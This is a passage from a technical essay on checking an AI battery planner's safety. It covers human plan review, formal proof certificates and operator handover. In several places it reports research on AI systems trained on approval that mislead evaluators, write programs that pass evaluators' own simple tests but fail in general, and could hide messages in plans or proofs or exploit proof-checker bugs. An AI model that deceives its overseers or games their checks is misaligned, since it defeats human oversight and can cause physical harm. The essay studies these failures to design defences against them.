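Most experiments on this apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to chatbots. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a learned imitation of human raters scores highly. In an early study with real evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers in three minutes each and 10 students to judge the programs in ten minutes each.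 After RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 9 percentage points and the share of programs by 14 points, while the share that was correct barely changed. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it.

In the programming experiment, the students tended to test each program with only a few simple cases, which the training could exploit. They averaged 2.4 cases per program in a pilot, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still failed in general, and the programs also became harder to read.

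In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the code behind the story experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the reward model was never given the story. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the original study provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

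Their correction makes the size of the original effect doubtful, but it also suggests when to worry. If neither the model nor whoever rewards it can tell what is true, the model can learn only to sound right. It is rewarded for being right when both have the facts. An approver who can learn battery 17's true temperature only from the plan is much like a judge who hasn't seen the story.

Delayed consequences create the same gap. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained one shopping assistant on ratings collected straight after the conversation, and another on ratings collected after the rater had learned more about how the purchase turned out. An AI supplied these ratings, and 200 people then tested the assistants. Straight after the conversation, they were about equally satisfied with both, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5, so these scores gave no reason to prefer the second. But 64% of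 the first assistant's customers regretted their decision, against 23% of the second's. On a scale where buying something unsuitable scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0, the first assistant averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports similar effects from optimising language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Simulated voters may be easier to fool than real ones.

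Newer work is less alarming. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human judgements of the kind developers use to train models. The answers people preferred were only slightly more agreeable than the ones they rejected, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The claim that models learn to flatter because raters reward flattery therefore looks too strong. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested political texts on 835 people. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments made its texts more persuasive (a standardised effect of 0.30), but further training on which arguments had persuaded people more added practically nothing (0.03).

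These results show that a system trained on approval can mislead its approvers without anyone intending it, especially where the approvers can't check the facts or see the consequences only later. Both conditions are common when someone approves a plan. The results don't justify assuming that every such system will mislead its approvers. None of the experiments used control plans or professional approvers, so they don't supply a figure for the 20% in the calculation, and a designer would have to measure it.

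### How well people review AI plans

The most worrying results come from *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), in which 248 people supervised an AI assistant on everyday tasks such as making payments and booking flights. Of these, 127 were given fixed plans and said whether they trusted them to produce a correct outcome. Three of the six plans were sound and three were flawed. Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of people trusted the sound plans, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. This nearly matches the third row of the table, though there was no sign that anyone had trained the planner to deceive.

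The match is inexact because stating trust in a plan is different from authorising it. The flawed plans also all belonged to the riskier tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a plan's flaws from the effect of the task's risk. One of the flawed plans worked in more than 70% of runs, so trusting it was fairly reasonable. Another put two actions into a single step, which made the assistant miss a transaction. When people couldn't edit that plan, it failed every time, yet between 80% and 89% of them had trusted it. Letting people edit the plans helped a little with that one but made the sound plans worse on average.

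Software professionals also skim the plans they are asked to approve. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents show them before changing any code. Six said they skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed them through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often reasoned that they could inspect or reverse the result later, which makes sense for code in a repository but not for a plan that could cause a battery fire. One practitioner said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

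Felder and colleagues then built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions, decisions and tests, and lets the reader comment on each. Sixteen developers each used it for one task and an ordinary planning mode for another. With the tool, review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average instead of 8.2, and requests for tests or evidence rose from 6 to 20. The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but did no better on a short comprehension quiz. More careful review may well justify more confidence, but the researchers didn't plant any flaws, so the study can't show whether the developers would have caught more with the tool.

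Small changes to the review can reduce overreliance on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before deciding, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to consider how changing a key step would affect the outcome, some did both and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it didn't make the work feel harder. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. People nevertheless found the question about changed steps more helpful, which suggests that review procedures shouldn't be chosen by what reviewers say about them.

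### Agreeing the specification first

The most thorough remedy is to settle the specification before the planner proposes anything, as in davidad's architecture. The guarantee then no longer depends on the approver's daily judgement. The company can keep the approver as an extra precaution, with a verified fallback to use whenever the approver rejects a plan.

That leaves everything people forgot to specify. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that explicit specifications usually leave out things we care about, which is why many researchers prefer to have AI infer what people want, and that requires a model of people. The market beside battery 12 is one such omission. If the approver notices it, the company should change the specification for every later plan instead of relying on the approver to notice again.

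A rejected plan can also influence the specification that was supposed to judge it. If the verifier rejects a lucrative plan because it exceeds a temperature limit by half a degree, someone will suggest relaxing the limit. A rule that changes take effect only after a delay, and that people decide on them without seeing the rejected plan, would weaken this influence. The rule doesn't help if an AI assistant had already shaped the specification during set-up.

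### An independent tool and a fixed format

The planner can submit only numbers, in this case 11,520 setpoints for the following day. A separate program, written by people who have no stake in the planner, turns them into the same few charts every morning, using its own model to predict temperatures. The planner can't add an argument, choose a flattering scale or leave out a battery that makes the plan look bad. Felder and colleagues' tool doesn't offer this protection, because the coding agent itself lists the assumptions and decides which choices to highlight. The tool helps a reader question the plan, but an agent trained on approval could learn to list only assumptions that look well supported.

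A fixed format controls how a plan is presented but not what it contains. If the charts show hourly averages, a planner under pressure to win approval will end up producing plans with dangerous four-minute peaks that the averages hide. The planner could also hide messages in the fine details of the setpoints, though a tool that rounds and averages them leaves less room for this. Someone therefore has to test the format by showing approvers flawed plans, and change it when they miss the flaws.

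The system must also carry out the plan that the person approved. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the accepted plans, the agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments that the researchers could assess from plans made with the tool, but only 11 of 18 from ordinary plans. The battery company can avoid this problem by sending the approved numbers directly to the converters, but the problem is harder to avoid if the plan is a paragraph that a second AI interprets.

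### Keeping approvals out of training

If nobody uses the approver's decisions to train the planner, the planner has less opportunity to learn what the approver likes, but the company gives up an easily available source of information about what makes a plan good. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, describes this as a general trade-off. Developers have to choose which measures of quality are more useful in training and which are more useful held back, because they depend on the held-back measures to evaluate the result. Since a battery planner can learn from temperatures, energy losses and power cuts, it seems better to keep the approvals out of training.

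Liang and colleagues' results support a compromise in which people rate a plan only after seeing what it led to. Their method shows raters simulated outcomes, so nobody has to experience the real ones first. The simulation must be independent of what the AI tells the rater, or the AI could again benefit from making the future look better than it will be. The simulation may also leave out what the company wanted a human approver to consider.

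Keeping approvals out of the training data doesn't stop selection for plans that the approver likes. The engineers will still hear about rejected plans in conversation, and the manager will still replace a planner that the approver dislikes. The company can reduce this by setting criteria for replacing planners in advance, based on physical measurements. If the planner began as a frontier model, the company can do little about the ratings that its original developer used.

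### Reviewers the system was never selected on

Another option is to bring in reviewers whose decisions have not been used to train the planner or choose between its versions. They should catch flaws that the regular approver misses out of habit. For example, they may read the last page of a plan when the regular approver never does.

But reviewers share many weaknesses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's political opinion. They then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies in conversations with new participants. With openly available models, this increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 percentage points, while the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. With leading commercial models, the gain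 was about 0.6 points. These effects are modest, but they occurred in people who had not contributed to the training. A planner selected on one engineer's approval may similarly have learned ways of getting approval that work on most engineers.

Fresh reviewers are most useful for measuring the pass rate that the calculation needs. The company can mix unmarked flawed plans of its own in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers approve. If a panel catches 50 out of 50 planted flaws, the company can be 95% confident that the panel would pass no more than about 6% of flaws like those. With 10% of plans flawed, under 1% of the approved plans would then be flawed. If the engineers use a panel's results to improve the planner, that panel can't give a clean measurement again, because the next version is partly a product of the panel's judgement.

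The 6% also applies only to the kinds of flaw the engineers thought to plant. Those will tend to be obvious to engineers, whereas the flaws that remain after months of rejection and debugging are the ones they don't notice.

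## Proof certificates and the people who rely on them

An approver can mistake a flawed plan for a sound one. A working proof checker doesn't make this mistake with proofs, because it only tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. So if the battery company can state "this policy is safe" as a theorem, nobody has to judge the AI's argument for it. People still have to decide what the theorem should be, and in ARIA's original plan an AI helps them write it.

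### A barrier certificate for a battery

Suppose the company wants proof that a battery's cells never get hotter than 50°C. It could get this from a barrier certificate, a function that separates the states the battery can reach from those it must never enter.

Let T be the temperature of the cells, A the temperature of the surrounding air, and u the charging rate in kilowatts. In a simple model with invented numbers, the temperature one minute later is

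T_next = T + 0.1(A − T) + 0.05u.

Each minute, the cells lose a tenth of the difference between their temperature and the air's, and gain 0.05 degrees for every kilowatt of charging power. The model doesn't predict the weather, so the air temperature can be anything up to 35 degrees. The control policy charges at 40 kilowatts while the cells are below 45 degrees and at 10 kilowatts otherwise. The cells start at 30 degrees or less.

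The AI proposes the function B(T) = T − 50, which must meet three conditions:

1. B(T) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting temperature.
2. B(T) > 0 at every forbidden temperature.
3. If B(T) ≤ 0 now, then B(T_next) ≤ 0 a minute later, for every air temperature the model allows.

The first two conditions clearly hold. The third needs checking only for the hottest air and the hottest cells at each charging rate. Cells below 45 degrees end the minute at no more than 0.9 × 45 + 3.5 + 2 = 46 degrees. Cells between 45 and 50 end it at no more than 0.9 × 50 + 3.5 + 0.5 = 49. The cells therefore can't cross the barrier in one minute, and so they can't cross it in any number of minutes.

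The checker tests, without simulating the battery, whether the certificate's arithmetic and logic correctly derive the three conditions from the model and the policy. If the policy always charged at 40 kilowatts, the third condition would fail, because cells at 50 degrees could reach 50.5. No other choice of B would satisfy all three conditions either, because the cells can climb towards 55 degrees under that policy.

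With a single variable, the barrier is just the temperature limit, which is easy to find. A realistic model also tracks the coolant, the charge and thousands of separate cells. B must then exclude some states in which the battery is still cool but can no longer avoid overheating. Such a function may be very hard to find, but the checker still tests only the three conditions.

### Soundness

A checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. The policy that always charges at 40 kilowatts has no valid proof of safety, so a sound checker will reject any safety proof the AI submits for it, however much the AI knows about psychology. In the earlier calculation of what an approval is worth, the pass rate for flawed plans would be zero, as long as the flaw makes the theorem false.

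However, checkers are software and can have bugs. Lean is a programming language in which people and AIs write proofs, and a small component called the kernel checks them. The kernel is one of the most widely used checkers, and it was unsound until the summer of 2026. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The release notes for Lean (2026) say a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted.

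A second, independently written checker offers some protection. Lean's developers list several in a June presentation, Lean (2026), and note that disagreements between them expose bugs that one checker alone would miss. One of these, nanoda, did not have the July bug in Lean. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, so a capable attacker could defeat both checkers. A checker that comes with its own proof of correctness is a stronger defence, and Dalrymple's 2024 thesis includes a plan to use one.

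People and AIs who reviewed Kumar's proof could tell that it was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* includes a bet on whether a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

### What people still have to judge

Even with a sound checker, people must judge whether the theorem matches what they meant, whether the world model is right, and whether the guarantee is good enough to justify running the system.

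Suppose the company asks for proof that "the battery's temperature never exceeds 50 degrees", and the AI writes a theorem about the average temperature of the battery's 100 cells. The proof is valid, and the checker accepts it. Later, 99 cells are at 49 degrees and one is burning at 140. The average is 49.91, so the theorem is still true.

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give a similar example from programming. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification.

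*Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of a statement that is much easier to check than its proof. The proof runs to hundreds of pages, but the statement is short, so a person only has to confirm that the formal version expresses the theorem. This seems easy when the terms already have trusted definitions. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the more exotic groups. To trust the proof, people may only need to understand a few hundred lines of checker, but they also have to understand the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

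The world model can be wrong even when the theorem matches the company's intentions. If dust blocked the battery's fans, the cells might lose only a fiftieth of the temperature difference each minute instead of a tenth, and the same policy would let them heat up towards 60 degrees. The certificate would still be valid, because it applies to a battery with working fans.

A true theorem about an accurate model may also not be enough to justify deployment. The theorem above covers overheating but not electric shocks or power cuts, and someone must decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally decided through collective deliberation, but no checker can confirm that this has happened.

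### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson's 2024 critique of formal verification in AI safety is mostly about the gap between a formal model and the physical system it describes. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a proof about anything physical can at best guarantee something about a rough approximation of it. He would find advocates' claims more reasonable if they offered only estimates of failure rates, but he reads them as promising rates of zero.

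He also asks how a buyer could know that a certificate describes the machine in front of them. The machine might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. To rule these out, an inspector would need the full design and permission to take the machine apart, and would have to keep inspecting it for as long as it was in use. Someone who uses an AI service over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on.

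Ammann answers both points in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She denies that the approach promises complete safety, and distinguishes three kinds of proof. The first establishes that a statement is true, as the battery certificate does. The second establishes an upper limit on a probability. The third shows only that an estimate would approach a correct limit given enough computation. Buyers need to know which kind they have, because the third doesn't guarantee that the current estimate is right.

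Ammann suggests using cryptography to show that a certificate belongs to a particular system and that nobody has altered it since. She accepts that this also requires trustworthy hardware. A signature could show that the battery company is running the controller the verifier approved, but not that the fans are clean.

A runtime monitor, which Ammann also recommends, could detect the blocked fans. With the cells at 45 degrees, the air at 35 and the battery charging at 10 kilowatts, the model predicts that the cells will cool to 44.5 degrees in the next minute, but with the fans blocked they would warm to 45.3. A good thermometer would show the difference within a few minutes, and the company could stop charging.

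Dickson is right that the certificate alone doesn't show the machine is safe. Ammann's remedies are sensible engineering, but they rely on signatures, measurements and inspections that a buyer has to ask for separately.

Independent checking can also take more computing power than the checker has. Anthropic asked the blogger behind Xena to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The blogger's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic provided temporary access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In a dispute between parties who don't trust each other, a checker would need a computer that the other side doesn't control.

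### AI-drafted models and specifications

The AI assistants that Dalrymple planned for set-up would have shown people drafts of the world model and the specification long before any certificate existed.

Ammann doesn't want AI to take over the modelling entirely, since its mistakes or hidden goals could then enter the model. She prefers narrow AI assistants that suggest changes and produce counterexamples, cases where the current specification gives a surprising result. She also suggests choosing counterexamples by how much the AI predicts they will surprise the person. That would probably help people find gaps, but it requires the assistant to predict how people will react. So a system could use a model of human responses during set-up even if its finished controller doesn't need one.

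An AI has far more influence over people when it drafts a world model than when it supplies a proof certificate. Once people have fixed the theorem, a certificate can only pass or fail. But suppose an AI drafts a world model that involves 200 decisions, such as which sources of heat to include, and each decision has two defensible answers. The AI can then choose from about 10⁶⁰ drafts, any of which engineers might accept. It can also try to persuade them by explaining its choices and answering objections.

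As with the deleted readings from battery 17, the checker can't detect a bad assumption in the model. An AI trying to get a dangerous policy past the checker could not forge a proof, but it might convince an engineer that the fans cool the cells five times as well as they do. An assistant that learned from engineers' approval might also propose the figure they hoped for without intending any harm.

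Errors in a draft also affect everything that people or AIs later build on it. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes AI agents that inherited a wrong definition and worked around it instead of correcting it. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert had to trace the problem to its source.

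### How often translation changes the meaning

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have asked AIs to translate ordinary statements into Lean. Lean can confirm that a translation compiles, and so is well-formed, but not that it has the intended meaning.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested this with 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful. People reviewed the disputed translations and confirmed that most were wrong, amounting to 23.8% of all the statements. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages greatly increased the share that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations the judges rejected, because the agent often fixed the syntax at the expense of the meaning.

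Newer models seem much better. One of the judges rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but a further AI review found only four were real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, so the true error rate could be higher. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, whereas no model will have seen the battery company's requirements.

AI translators may do worst when the original contains a mistake. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, a student's small slip prevented the translation from compiling, and the system silently corrected it. An engineer who writes a contradictory requirement might likewise get back a consistent specification and never learn about the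 contradiction.

Errors that make a formal statement false are easier to catch than errors that make it too weak. Xena shows a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero (0³ + 0³ = 0³), so no proof of it will compile. But a statement that is weaker than intended is often easier to prove. An AI that tries many translations and keeps the ones it can prove will therefore tend to discard statements that are too strong and keep those that are too weak, which are the dangerous ones in a safety specification.

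OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how readers can misunderstand a valid proof even when nobody has mistranslated it. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The Xena blogger reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results. It has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those had Lean code. The blogger knows of no reason why the Lean code should fail closer checks, but someone who heard only that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proved its main result.

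Safety requirements may be harder to translate than mathematics, because words such as "overheat" and "harm" have no agreed formal definitions. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), language models wrote specifications for programs that contained errors. A good specification should have exposed the error, but only about a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax counted as correct.

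### How well reviewers notice

People aren't very good at catching these errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether a set of formal constraints would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to call specifications valid, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. Participants who already knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

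Experts given plenty of time do better but still miss mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) translated 50 major theorems into Lean by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the audits found that the published theorem itself lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

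Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a faithful translation. One statement that Zhang and colleagues used says that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but does not contain the identity, so the translation is false. Three reviewers scored it 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The reviewer who gave it full marks probably read it as a mathematician would, without thinking about the library's convention.

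Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. *Fyan* (2026) rechecked 300 labelled translations against a single strict criterion and changed 56 labels from consistent to inconsistent. A company should therefore settle what "faithful" means before asking anyone to sign off a specification.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to show people only whether the proof passed. This hides any comments and reassuring names in the proof file, such as "battery_is_safe" for the theorem about average temperature. The result should come from a separate checker rather than from the software in which the AI wrote the proof. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to show blue checkmarks beside a nonsensical proof by exploiting a bug outside the kernel.

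An operator or approver who sees only "pass" can't tell what the AI has proved, and many people will take it to mean that the battery is safe. The company can print the guarantee and its main assumptions beside the result, in words that people agreed beforehand. The AI shouldn't write that summary, because that would again let its choice of words affect what people do.

A second remedy is to regenerate proofs in a standard form. A theorem usually has many proofs, and an AI could choose among them to send a message to an engineer who reads the proof. A separate program could take the theorem, discard the AI's proof and find its own, perhaps using the AI's barrier function as a hint. This is worthwhile mainly if people read the proofs. Converting a proof to a standard format also blocks some, but not all, attacks on the checker. According to later release notes for Lean, some kernel bugs can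 be exploited only if a malicious program runs alongside the checker, while others can be exploited even after the conversion.

Neither of these remedies helps if the theorem is wrong. To guard against that, someone other than the AI that drafted the specification has to write or check it.

Amster and colleagues tested a way to check whether a formal specification matches its requirement. An AI that has never seen the requirement translates the specification back into English, and a second AI compares the translation with the requirement. On average across faithful and unfaithful specifications, this method was right 88–93% of the time, compared with 83–89% for the best single AI that saw both texts. But most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, and for Lean the share of defective statements caught fell from 95.9% to 88.4%. A safety team would usually prefer false alarms to missed defects,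 so this evidence doesn't favour the method for their purposes.

Comparing several independent translations looks more promising for ambiguous requirements. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translates a requirement several times and uses a solver to test whether the versions are equivalent. If the versions keep disagreeing, the requirement may have more than one reading, and a person edits it.

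For example, "the chance of a cell overheating in any year must stay below one in a hundred thousand" could apply to each cell or to all of a battery's cells together. If a battery has 5,000 cells, the first reading allows up to a 5% chance each year that at least one of them overheats. An engineer who sees both versions can choose between them without reading formal logic. The method fails if every translator picks the same wrong reading, which is quite likely when they have learned from similar text.

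People can also test a specification on cases whose answer they already know. If the company feeds in a record with one cell at 140 degrees and the rest at 49, the specification about average temperature will accept it, and the mistake becomes obvious. AI can help find such cases. Browning and colleagues' audits show that it can catch errors experts have missed, and people can check each error it reports. That makes an AI safer as a critic than as an author, although it can still leave a flaw unreported. The company should use a critic from a different developer and shouldn't tell it which specification would be easiest for the planner to meet.

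Writing everything by hand would be slow. Browning and colleagues spent ten months on 50 statements, 36 of which were in the easiest of their five categories. The battery company can probably write its specification by hand, because it needs only a few short statements about fires, shocks and power cuts. The world model is much longer, so the company will be tempted to let an AI draft it. If it does, its engineers should identify the assumptions that the safety proof depends on most, such as how quickly the fans cool the cells, and check them with their own measurements.

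## Operator displays, alarms and handover to a person

A battery can stop matching the model behind its certificate, for instance when a thermometer sticks. Companies often cover such failures by assuming that an operator will step in. Writing this assumption into a safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough to run) adds a human-response model to it, even if the assumption is only the line "the operator will disconnect the battery". The guarantee then holds only if the operator notices the problem, understands it and acts in time.

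### What the handover assumes

Suppose the thermometer that guides battery 17's controller sticks at 44 degrees. In the simple model from the barrier certificate, the policy charges at 40 kilowatts whenever the reading is below 45, so the battery keeps charging at that rate however hot it gets. A separate thermometer sets off an alarm when the cells pass 46 degrees, the hottest they should get in normal operation. With the air at 35 degrees, the cells reach the 50-degree limit about five and a half minutes later. The handover works only if

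t_notice + t_understand + t_act ≤ t_available.

An operator who takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out which thermometer is right and one to disconnect the battery has about half a minute to spare. A screen that takes an extra minute to refresh would use up that margin.

The operator may also fail altogether. Suppose operators notice 99% of such alarms, understand 95% of those they notice, and act in time on 90% of those they understand. They then prevent about 85% of the failures. If a thermometer sticks in this way once in a thousand battery-years, the chance of overheating is about 1.5 in 10,000 per year, or 15 times a limit of one in 100,000. To meet the limit, operators would have to succeed 99% of the time, and the company would need about 300 realistic drills without a failure to be 95% confident that they do.

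Even this calculation is optimistic if it uses success rates from ordinary alarms, because the fault that creates the danger may also confuse the operator.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on Boeing's 737 MAX was ordinary software, not AI, but its output was confined to control commands. It could only move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail that helps hold the nose up or down. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed it down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

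Faulty sensors gave false high readings on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the reasoning behind the design in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS movement as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly.

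| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | Several other warnings came on during the same flights, and neither accident crew immediately began the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | After the Ethiopian crew apparently cut power to the stabiliser motor, they still had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level |
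| The pilot immediately trims away the extra force | The Ethiopian captain began about 3 seconds after a 9-second movement had ended, and reversed only part of it |
| Trained crews follow the procedure they have memorised | The Lion Air crew countered the movements one at a time, more than 20 of them in six minutes, and didn't fully counter the last few |

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, but it produced the unwanted stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating the broken sensor that would cause it. A broken sensor also shakes the captain's control column to warn of a stall and sets off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The test pilots had none of these distractions, so the tests did not show how pilots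 would respond to an actual sensor failure.

A third crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After the stabiliser had moved several times, the captain cut power to its motor, restored it, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The aircraft landed safely. The three crews responded very differently to much the same fault, so a safety case that describes one standard pilot leaves out responses that matter.

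*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the assumed reaction time to guidance in which the FAA presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, another inquiry into the aircraft, found no studies to support the guidance on reaction times.

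Boeing had evidence against the figure. In a 2012 simulator test, one pilot responded in about four seconds with a colleague's help, while the other took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. If only one pilot in a hundred were that slow, a test of two pilots would have about a 2% chance of including a slow one. Boeing repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee's staff found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

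The assumption about pilots also affected the hardware. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time because Boeing's assessment didn't rate the hazard as severe enough to require a second, although the version on a US Air Force tanker used two. If a designer leaves out a component because of an assumption about how people will respond, and the assumption is wrong, the system has neither the component nor the expected response to protect it.

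Boeing had also discussed repeated MCAS movements and judged them no worse than a single one. According to the committee's report, Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that two movements made the control column too heavy to move if the pilot did not respond. The equivalent mistake for a battery would be to show that an operator can handle one alarm and assume that the operator can also handle the twentieth.

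The NTSB recommended that manufacturers examine every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming pilots will respond correctly. It also asked the FAA to develop reliable ways to test such assumptions. A company should not rely on an operator's response in its safety case until it has tested that response with all the alarms a real fault would cause.

### The 2003 blackout

The 737 MAX crews had too many warnings, but operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy received none during the North American blackout of 14 August 2003 because their alarm software had stopped. They took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

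| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled soon after its last valid alarm |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information |
| 14:41 | The main server failed, and the stalled alarm program moved to the backup |
| 14:54 | The backup failed too, and an automatic message went to the computer staff |
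| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines touched a tree and disconnected |
| 15:08 | The computer staff restarted the main server and thought they had fixed everything |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines disconnected after touching trees |
| 15:42 | An operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working |
| About 16:06 | The failures began to spread rapidly across the grid |

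The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people. For most of that afternoon, FirstEnergy's system was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring organisations. The operators could have found out what was happening by searching through their screens, but they had no indication that they needed to. The computer staff knew about the server failures but didn't tell the control room.

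The displays contained clues that were easy to miss. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid measurement as a flat line, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Operators also received phone calls from people with better information, but used their own outdated data to discount the calls.

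The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, held the operators partly responsible. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) pointed out that they had received no new alarms for more than 90 minutes before they began to suspect a fault (88 by the Task Force's times). Silence is more suspicious when alarms are usually frequent. If a control room gets an alarm every ten minutes on average, at random, the chance of 88 quiet minutes is about one in 6,600. If a well-controlled battery sets off one alarm a month, 88 quiet minutes are normal. Operators can therefore learn less from silence as the AI gets better at running the batteries.

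A regular signal from separate hardware solves only part of this problem, because it may show that a computer is running even when its alarm program isn't working. When FirstEnergy's computer staff ran start-up checks at 15:08, every expected program appeared to be working. The battery company should instead send a harmless test alarm from the thermometer's input all the way to the operator's screen, and have a separate timer sound a buzzer if the test alarm doesn't arrive. With a test every five minutes, operators would discover a failure like FirstEnergy's within about five minutes.

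They would also need a plan for what to do next. When the FirstEnergy operators finally reported the problem, the computer staff discussed restarting the whole system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even fewer tools until it finished. A battery company can avoid this choice by having the batteries switch to a verified fallback whenever the alarms fail.

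### How readily people follow wrong advice

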